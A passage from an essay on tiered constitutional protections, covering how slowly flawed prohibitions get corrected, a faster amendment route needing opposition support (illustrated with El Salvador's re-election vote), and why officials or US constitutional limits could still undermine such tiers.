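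Even if everyone agrees on the correction, it has to wait for an election. The wait could be from six months to four and a half years, and it averages two and a half years if the problem is equally likely to arise at any time. People could die at festivals in the meantime. A ban on using such systems against people, wherever they are, would have avoided this mistake, but drafters can't foresee every case.

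A faster route could let 134 members change a core prohibition in one vote, provided a majority of the members outside the governing parties agree. El Salvador's vote for unlimited re-election would have failed this test. Bukele's party held 54 of the 60 seats and the amendment got 57 votes, so if his party voted together, only three of the other six members supported it, one short of a majority. A change made this way could lapse a year after the next election unless the new parliament confirms it. A leader might still bribe opposition members or set up a fake opposition party, so the faster route shouldn't apply to the amendment rules.

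### Failures the tiers can't prevent

The tiers only work if officials apply the rules. War on the Rocks reports that Congress passed a sanctions bill against Russia in September 2026 and that Trump soon issued a waiver in Moscow's favour. A ban on waivers in tier 1 would make a similar waiver illegal, but officials could still disobey it. A leader could also cut the commissioner's budget or hide a change from the commissioner. The design could guarantee the commissioner funding and access to classified systems, but the staff would still need to find what officials were hiding.

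The US would also struggle to adopt tier 1. One Congress can't bind the next by statute, so core limits that bind later Congresses would require a constitutional amendment. The existing layers of US law already form rough tiers, but amending the Constitution is far harder than changing a statute, and an ordinary act of Congress can't create a tier in between.
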